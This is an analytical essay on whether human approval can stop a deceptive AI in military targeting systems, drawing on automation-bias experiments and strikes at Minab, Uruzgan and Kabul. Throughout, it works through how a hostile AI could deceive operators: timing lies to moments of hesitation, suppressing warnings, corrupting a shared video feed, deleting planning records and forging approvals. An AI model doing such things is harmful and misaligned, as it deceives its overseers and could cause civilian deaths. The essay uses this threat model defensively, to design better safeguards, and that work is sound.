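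Human review prevented the operation, so the case partly supports those who defend human approval. But the review came very late, and it isn't clear what prompted it. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) contrasts the incident with Petrov's refusal to believe a missile warning in 1983. One difference is that Petrov knew a machine had produced his warning, while the officials who prepared to board the ship were reading what looked like a colleague's work and had no special reason to doubt it.

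### Random advice in a simulated drone war

People often say they wouldn't defer to a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of robot and human advisers on ethical military decisions, participants with a robot adviser frequently questioned whether a program could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. One called it "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust it for advice.

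That attitude protects a crew less than it seems to, because a hostile AI only has to persuade them that the man in the courtyard is the man they are looking for, not that killing is right. The participants were also describing their own reasoning, and people can be poor judges of what influenced them.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that measured people's behavior in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight greyscale pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children,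 and never learned which answers were right.

The robot told them that it could make mistakes, but its advice was worthless because the robot disagreed with half of their answers at random.

| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision on whether to fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
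| Accuracy before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed with them, the online participants did worse than chance. Participants who heard the robot agree became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than its image on a screen. In the online experiment, people deferred to a talking humanoid 67.9 per cent of the time and to a text-only machine, which is much more like targeting software, 65.1 per cent of the time.

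However, people were more likely to change their answer when it had been wrong, and less likely to change it when they had identified civilians. An AI would therefore find it somewhat harder to bring about a wrongful strike than to prevent a justified one.

The experiment also tested memory, because the symbol had disappeared before the robot spoke. People rated their initial confidence at about 55 out of 100, and someone that unsure has good reason to consider a second opinion. But they were wrong to keep trusting a robot that contradicted them half the time. A Reaper crew with an accurate display can look at the house again, so these figures probably overstate how often the crew would defer to the machine. The figures may be more accurate for an operator who has only five seconds, the minimum some reformers propose.

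Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise. Their laboratory participants came from a university.

### Friend or foe in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a much larger experiment, with 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised five times with feedback, then faced ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The advice was wrong half the time, at random.

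Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers. That figure includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them, which is partly why it looks much lower than the rate in the drone simulation. Random advice on a two-answer question will contradict a person about half the time, however accurate the person is. If almost nobody changed an answer after the advice agreed with them, as in the drone simulation, participants changed their answers in about 46 per cent of disagreements. Some of those changes corrected mistakes, since half the advice was right.

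People who knew a little about AI deferred to it most. Those with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing an answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course could make them more deferential. But the experiment compared people who already differed in many ways and did not train anyone. Real expertise was also scarce, with only 25 of the 9,016 participants answering both knowledge questions correctly.

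People who were better at the task were also less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. But people followed advice from a human analyst with extensive training about 24 per cent of the time, regardless of their own skill. A hostile AI might therefore have more success with skilled operators if it posed as an experienced colleague.

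Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to assume they would do it differently from anyone else. But their own finding about practice scores suggests that a trained crew, being more skilled, would be less inclined to follow the software's advice, good or bad. A crew may also have used the same software for months and found it reliable, as no volunteer had, which could make them more inclined to follow it. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

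### Errors that an adversary chooses

The machine's errors in both experiments were random, which is an easier test than deliberate deception. Some random errors are absurd, and people may stop trusting a machine that makes many errors, whereas a hostile AI could give excellent advice for a year and lie once.

Suppose an operator identifies targets correctly 80 per cent of the time, the software does so 98 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 21 per cent of targets (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.212). The software will be right in 92 per cent of those disagreements (0.196 ÷ 0.212), so it is sensible for the operator to defer to it. Deferring would leave the operator vulnerable to deliberately false advice, even without automation bias.

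A hostile AI could also wait to lie until an operator was unsure. In the laboratory version of the drone simulation, people who changed their answer when the machine disagreed had initially rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. An AI might be able to detect such hesitation, perhaps from how long the operator took to answer.

An AI's consistent errors can affect people even after its advice stops. In one of the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images with help from a biased AI and then worked alone. They kept making the AI's characteristic mistakes, with no sign of improvement over the trials, and extended them to ambiguous cases. If analysts respond the same way, switching off a hostile AI would not immediately restore their judgement. Unlike a single lie, though, a consistent bias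 would leave a pattern for auditors to find.

### Patriot and Aegis

An armed force can make its operators more or less likely to question a machine. Horowitz and Kahn point out that established practice favoured the automated settings in the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly jets in 2003. This made it easier for a software error to lead to a decision to fire. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, also list trust in the system among the causes of the shootdowns. They advise designers to assume that people who hand over any control to a machine have handed over all of it.

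They describe a different practice on US Navy ships that use Aegis, a combat system that can also fire automatically. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the coming mission and decides how the system should behave in various circumstances. The board turns these decisions into packages of rules, and the captain chooses when to activate one. The crew can therefore debate and decide how far to trust the automation before the mission begins.

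This preparation could make it harder for a hostile AI to rush people into a decision, because they would already have considered it. But the comparison doesn't show how much the preparation helps. Nobody has measured how often Patriot and Aegis crews catch the same error, and in 2024 the crew of the Gettysburg, an Aegis ship, mistook a friendly jet for a missile. The packages are also software, so an intruder might be able to change them after the board had finished.

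### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. The fullest public account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and who describe many small failures, none of which was decisive alone.

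The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main American intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by about 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows bright paint, a football pitch and play markings. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that the targeting staff used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. Imagery of that age would date from about 2019 and should have shown the changes, so the staff's pictures may have been older or unclear.

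At least one analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) refers to later reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. Ignoring a warning is a different failure from never receiving it, and the public evidence doesn't establish whether both occurred.

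Some details of AI's role are unclear. Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. The officials said some people at Central Command, which ran the strike, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why those people expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

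If the officials are right, the staff treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. This is harder to guard against than a wrong recommendation, because there is no statement on the screen to question. A hostile AI could exploit the same habit by suppressing a warning or leaving an incorrect record in place. At Minab, though, the information was out of date, which is not evidence that a machine deceived anyone. Anyone who had looked at a recent commercial image would have had good reason to object.

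It isn't publicly clear who approved the strike. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review it, although such reviews had become routine in recent years. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the number of these specialists by about 90 per cent across several Pentagon teams, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. According to the Los Angeles Times, officials had also decided not to involve the group in planning, and it is unclear whether a review would have saved the school.

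American reports put the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, gives 168 civilians. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) attributes a figure of at least 168 children to Iranian state media, possibly because somebody mistook the total for the number of children.

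In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The White House dismissed their work, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for months, but senior officials planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October. Until the report appears, the account of AI's role rests mainly on anonymous officials who cannot be questioned.

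### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. Just Security describes this as ten times what staff could process before Maven. It also cites a sworn Pentagon declaration that more than 2,000 munitions were used against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours.

Staff chose many of the targets before the war began, so the rate of strikes doesn't show how quickly people reviewed them. Fifty people working 20 hours each could have spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets. But the officials in the Pentagon inquiry say that the order for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets, and that Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. At ten minutes a target, the one remaining civilian-harm specialist at Central Command would have needed about 167 hours to look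 at 1,000 targets.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Hegseth had told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. Both claims could be true, because a commander can make every final decision and still rely on information that software supplies.

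War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at this speed. It proposes that they redesign oversight, agree early on which judgements should remain human, and use the same technology to strengthen review. The proposal is an opinion and has not been tested, but it does not assume that adding a person to the end of a fast process will slow it enough to catch mistakes.

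### Training, doubt and time

Defenders of human approval can reply that better training, explicit warnings and more time would help people catch bad advice, and there is some evidence for each.

Training has the best support as a way to help people catch wrong advice. Skilled participants in the aircraft experiment gave way to the AI less often, and knowledge of AI seemed to help people who were bad at the task. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the changes made after an AI contradicted them corrected an error, and the other half introduced one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent were corrections. The experiment doesn't prove that a course would produce the same improvement in soldiers, but an armed force could easily test this.

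General warnings seem to do little. The robot in the drone simulation said it was fallible, and most people still deferred to it. In the aircraft experiment, participants changed their answers only about 1.7 percentage points less often when the researchers described the AI as still in testing than when they described it as extensively tested.

A warning about particular conditions may be more useful, because the operator then knows when to double-check. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell to 30 per cent in snow. A crew that knew this would check carefully in snow, but the warning would not protect them from a hostile AI that deliberately misidentified targets in clear weather.

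More time helps if the operator has something to examine. Participants in the drone simulation had unlimited time to decide, but they had nothing left to look at. In the aircraft experiment, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both shorter deadlines and more obscured aircraft, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the shorter deadlines. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship had both time and a document to reread.

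Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing it only when they ask. They cite an experiment in which measures that encouraged careful thought reduced overtrust in advice on healthy meals. However, their own participants committed to an answer before the robot gave its answer, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. An operator may also need to write down the evidence for their first judgement, so that they can weigh that evidence, and not just a fading impression, against the machine's advice.

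After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some. This should reduce mistakes from old data, but it may also encourage staff to rely on Maven for warnings, the habit the officials criticised. A hostile AI inside Maven could also switch the warnings off.

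Several of the military AI bills before the Senate in 2026 would require operator training. One, from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review, though a hostile AI would try to make a false target look routine. Another, from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to study when AI improves or degrades human performance. Just Security notes that none of the bills explains how training should counter automation bias, or how much time and independent information an operator needs.

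## What a second approver and repeated strikes change

If a hostile AI can deceive one operator, an obvious remedy is to require a second person to agree. Armed forces already do this with nuclear weapons. Their rule, called two-person control, requires two qualified people for an action, each able to detect if the other does something wrong. Whether it would help a drone crew depends on how easily one deception could fool both people.

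### The nuclear two-person rule

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out the Two-Person Concept, a rule meant to ensure that nobody acting alone can carry out an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon. Units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must have passed a reliability screening, know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. They must step in if they see one. A unit must report a violation even if a person alone in the zone only had the opportunity to tamper with the weapon.

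Several precautions protect against two people failing together. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and a guard who controls entry to the zone cannot partner with somebody inside it. The people who store certain tamper-evident seals cannot also install them. In missile silos, a launch requires two keys, which President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes as too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed.

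The Air Force instruction's mix of tamper control and reliability screening suggests that the two-person rule is meant to stop a disloyal or unstable insider, though the instruction doesn't describe that person. U.S. Air Force doctrine lists the rule alongside reliability screening and permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons. The rule suits this threat because the insider has to do something wrong in front of his partner, such as opening a panel he has no reason to open.

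A deceived operator does nothing that his partner would recognise as wrong, because both are correctly following the procedure for what the screen shows.

### Two seats in a Reaper cockpit

The U.S. Air Force manual for Reaper crews has no equivalent of the nuclear rule. It lists attacks, along with taxiing, take-off and landing, among the "critical phases of flight" that require a second person in the cockpit. This suggests the second person is there mainly to share the work and keep the aircraft safe. The manual doesn't require each crew member to identify the target separately, but it leaves wartime procedures to regional orders, which may be stricter.

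A sensor operator can still stop some strikes. If he refused to keep the laser on the target, the Hellfire missile would probably miss. This power is a by-product of how the missile is guided, and he would not have it over a weapon that needs no laser. He can always object aloud, but he would be objecting to the officer who commands the aircraft.

The manual does require separate views for take-off and landing, when the sensor operator must select a different camera and video source from the pilot's, presumably so that one fault can't cut off both views. The chapter on attacks has no such requirement. Even if it did, the pilot and sensor operator would still not be independent checks, because both cameras would normally send their pictures over the same link to the same control station. A second camera would therefore protect the crew much better against a broken lens than against an intruder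 in the station's software.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose an AI has a 0.2 chance of deceiving any one approver. If the approvers' errors are independent, its chance of deceiving both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the second approver stops four out of five strikes the first would have allowed.

Now suppose that half of each person's risk comes from a common cause, such as an altered video feed. The AI has a 0.1 chance of deceiving both people through the feed, and roughly a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 chance of deceiving each of them in some other way, for a total of about 0.11. If all the risk comes from the feed, the total is 0.2 and the second person adds no protection.

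| Share of the risk with a common cause | One approver | Two approvers | Three approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| Half | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.101 |
| All | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If half the risk is shared, even a hundred approvers would leave a 0.1 chance of a wrongful strike. Cutting the shared part from 0.1 to 0.02 would lower the risk to about 0.03 with only two approvers. A commander who can make only one improvement should therefore usually choose a separate source of information over another approver.

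The calculation assumes that people stay equally careful when they know somebody else is checking, but they may not. If having a partner raised each person's chance of being fooled from 0.2 to 0.3, two people watching the same altered feed would be a worse safeguard than one person working alone.

### Two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the military's investigations, the fighters were under several layers of control. They flew as a pair, and controllers in an AWACS radar aircraft watched the area. The AWACS also carried a command post, the Airborne Command Element, with authority to stop a fighter attack.

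The AWACS crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area, but nobody told the F-15 pilots, even when they twice reported unknown contacts. After failing to identify the helicopters electronically, each pilot made one pass, at a speed and distance that made him unlikely to see their markings. The lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, which are Soviet-designed helicopters. He asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman didn't say that he had not been able to identify them. Each pilot then shot down one helicopter.

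The AWACS crew had information of their own and the wingman had taken his own look, so the problem was not that everyone relied on the same data. The AWACS crew's knowledge never reached the pilots, and the wingman kept his doubt to himself. The helicopter crews couldn't correct the mistake either, because they were on a different radio frequency.

The pilots were also supposed to report unknown aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, and they didn't. Commanders had repeated that requirement about a week earlier, after other F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off an intercept. The accident board thought the missing report mattered little because the command post already knew about the intercept. If so, people with the authority to stop the attack knew it might happen and did not intervene.

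An officer in a missile silo can prevent a launch by doing nothing, because both keys have to turn, whereas the attack over Iraq would go ahead unless somebody objected. If the lead pilot had needed a clear "yes" from his wingman, the wingman's uncertainty might have saved the helicopters. The lead pilot had time to ask, since officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat and the pilots had no need to hurry.

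Within a day, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily order for air operations. This should help prevent a similar accident, but an AI with access to the planning network might be able to delete a flight from the order.

### The convoy in Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, believing they carried insurgents. The vehicles held more than 30 civilians. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, 2010) put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) notes that Americans had tracked the convoy for more than four hours, among them a Predator crew in Nevada, video analysts in Florida known as screeners, an AC-130 crew and special forces soldiers on the ground.

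Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the events from the military's investigation file. The Predator crew expected insurgents and interpreted almost everything as confirmation. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the sensor operator took it as a sign that they were Taliban. When no weapons were visible, the pilot said the men were hiding them under their clothes. The pilot, the sensor operator and the coordinator who relayed messages to them kept reinforcing one another's interpretations, so three people gave little more protection than one.

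The screeners interpreted the same video differently. They reported children beside one of the vehicles. Later they said that the convoy was leaving the area and was too far from the American troops to be circling round to attack. But they had no direct line to the JTAC, who was with the troops. They could only send text messages to the Predator crew and a headquarters in Kandahar. The pilot quickly passed on their report of a possible rifle, but he changed "two children" to "two possible children", and nobody told the JTAC that the screeners thought the convoy was leaving.

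The Los Angeles Times (2011) reports that the captain who ordered the strike relied partly on analysis by a civilian contractor who oversaw the screeners. This is consistent with the crew dismissing the screeners' doubts, because the captain received the screeners' analysis through the crew. The screeners' commander in Florida had doubled the number of people in every position, but the extra analysts had the same narrow view of the ground and no better way to reach the captain.

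The pilot later told investigators that treating the convoy as a threat was the "most conservative" choice, because it protected the troops. That concern was reasonable, but it meant that when he was in doubt, he favoured the interpretation that led to an attack. Military investigators concluded that the crew had ignored or downplayed evidence that the convoy was harmless, and that command posts had failed to analyse the situation properly.

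Officers further up the chain of command didn't correct the mistake. Staff at Bagram had told their colonel that the troops were already in contact with the enemy. He walked into his operations centre, asked, "Have we dropped?" and then telephoned Kandahar, where the commander understood him to want a strike. The helicopter crews also thought they were answering an emergency, although the captain had asked for aircraft only as a precaution. They couldn't see the Predator's video, and the error was exposed only when they saw the people directly, after the attack had begun. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), they stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing.

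Uruzgan is an imperfect model for a hostile AI because the video was genuine. People can misread genuine video in different ways, so a second viewer of the same feed is useful, as the screeners showed when they reported children. If an AI had removed the children from the feed, the screeners would have had none to report.

### When one wrongful strike follows another

Scharre's fail-safe argument depends on people learning of one bad strike in time to prevent the next. Suppose, again for illustration, that each wrongful strike has a 0.1 chance of exposure before the next one. The chance that 20 in a row go unexposed is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Exposure becomes more likely than not after seven strikes, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. On average, the first exposure would come with the tenth strike, so many people could die even if the campaign eventually failed.

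This protection fails when strikes are simultaneous, because nobody has time to learn from one before the others happen. If 20 crews fire within a few minutes, there may still be an 88 per cent chance that somebody exposes at least one of the strikes, but only after all 20 have happened.

The AI would need 20 approvals at about the same time, which would be difficult to get if the crews judged their targets independently. With a 0.2 chance of deceiving each crew, it could expect about four strikes, and some of the 16 crews that refused would probably raise the alarm. If all 20 crews relied on one corrupted source, the average would still be four, but there would be a 0.8 chance of no strikes and a 0.2 chance of all 20.

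Twenty unplanned strikes would attract attention on a quiet day but would be much harder to notice on a day like the first of the war with Iran, when 20 false targets would have been at most 2 per cent of the total. A commander could stagger strikes that depend on the same source and check the results of the first few before allowing the rest. But staggering them would warn the enemy, so a force opening a war would probably reject the idea.

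### Nineteen days in Kabul

Checking the results of one strike can also take longer than the time before the next. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed up to 10 civilians, including seven children, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. The next day, General Hank Taylor said the strike had "successfully hit the target", according to Rev's *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30* (2021).

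On 1 September General Mark Milley, then America's most senior military officer, said that the strike had met all the criteria for an engagement. He also argued that it was reasonable to conclude from secondary explosions that the car had contained explosives. Good Morning America, which quotes him, published a photograph of residents beside the damaged vehicle the day after the strike.

The Pentagon admitted its mistake on 17 September, 19 days after the strike. PBS NewsHour's *Pentagon admits to civilian deaths in Kabul strike* (2021) reports that a review found the strike had killed only civilians. Until then, the Pentagon had acknowledged civilian deaths but called the mission a success. Learning of the deaths had therefore not been enough for officials to realize that they had attacked the wrong person.

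A delay like this would greatly weaken the protection that repetition gives. Suppose an AI caused one wrongful strike a day, and each had a 0.1 chance of being exposed as wrongful, but only after 19 days. On average, the first strike to be exposed would be the tenth, and another 18 would follow before its exposure.

The Air Force's investigator, Lieutenant General Sami Said, warned against drawing general conclusions from a "very unique" strike, carried out quickly in a dangerous place. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* doubts that the problems were so exceptional. The strike also happened in a capital city and received a lot of press attention. The delay could have been longer after a strike on a remote village, which might have received very little.

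### Separate data, communications and command

A second approver needs an independent source of evidence about the target, such as another aircraft flown from a different control station or a soldier who can see the building. The evidence must also bear on the point in doubt.

*‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* (Mahshie, 2021) reports that a strike cell in Qatar made a series of assumptions over the eight hours before the Kabul strike. The cell was watching a white Corolla and saw a computer bag change hands, which seemed significant three days after a deadly attack at the airport. Said, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, thought the intelligence was probably sound and the error lay in linking it to that house and car. A second drone would have shown the same car and bag, so somebody who knew the driver could have been much more useful.

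With separate communications, the second approver could reach whoever can stop the weapon without going through the first approver. The Florida screeners had no such route to the JTAC, and Said found communication breakdowns in Kabul between the strike cell and the team operating the surveillance equipment. Against a hostile AI, the route should also avoid the network that carries the orders, because the AI might otherwise block a refusal or forge an approval.

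The second approver should not report to the first, or to an officer who is pressing for the strike. He should record what he sees before hearing the others' conclusions, so that he doesn't start from their interpretation. The weapon should also require his active consent, perhaps through a code only he holds, so that silence or a broken link stops the strike.

All this would take a lot of time, people and equipment. A force that can watch a house all day could often send a second aircraft or wait for someone to get closer, but a soldier under fire with a small drone usually could not. If a force can manage only one of the three measures, separate data should come first against an AI that alters displays, because a second approver with his own radio and commander could catch a reckless colleague but not a false picture that they both relied on.
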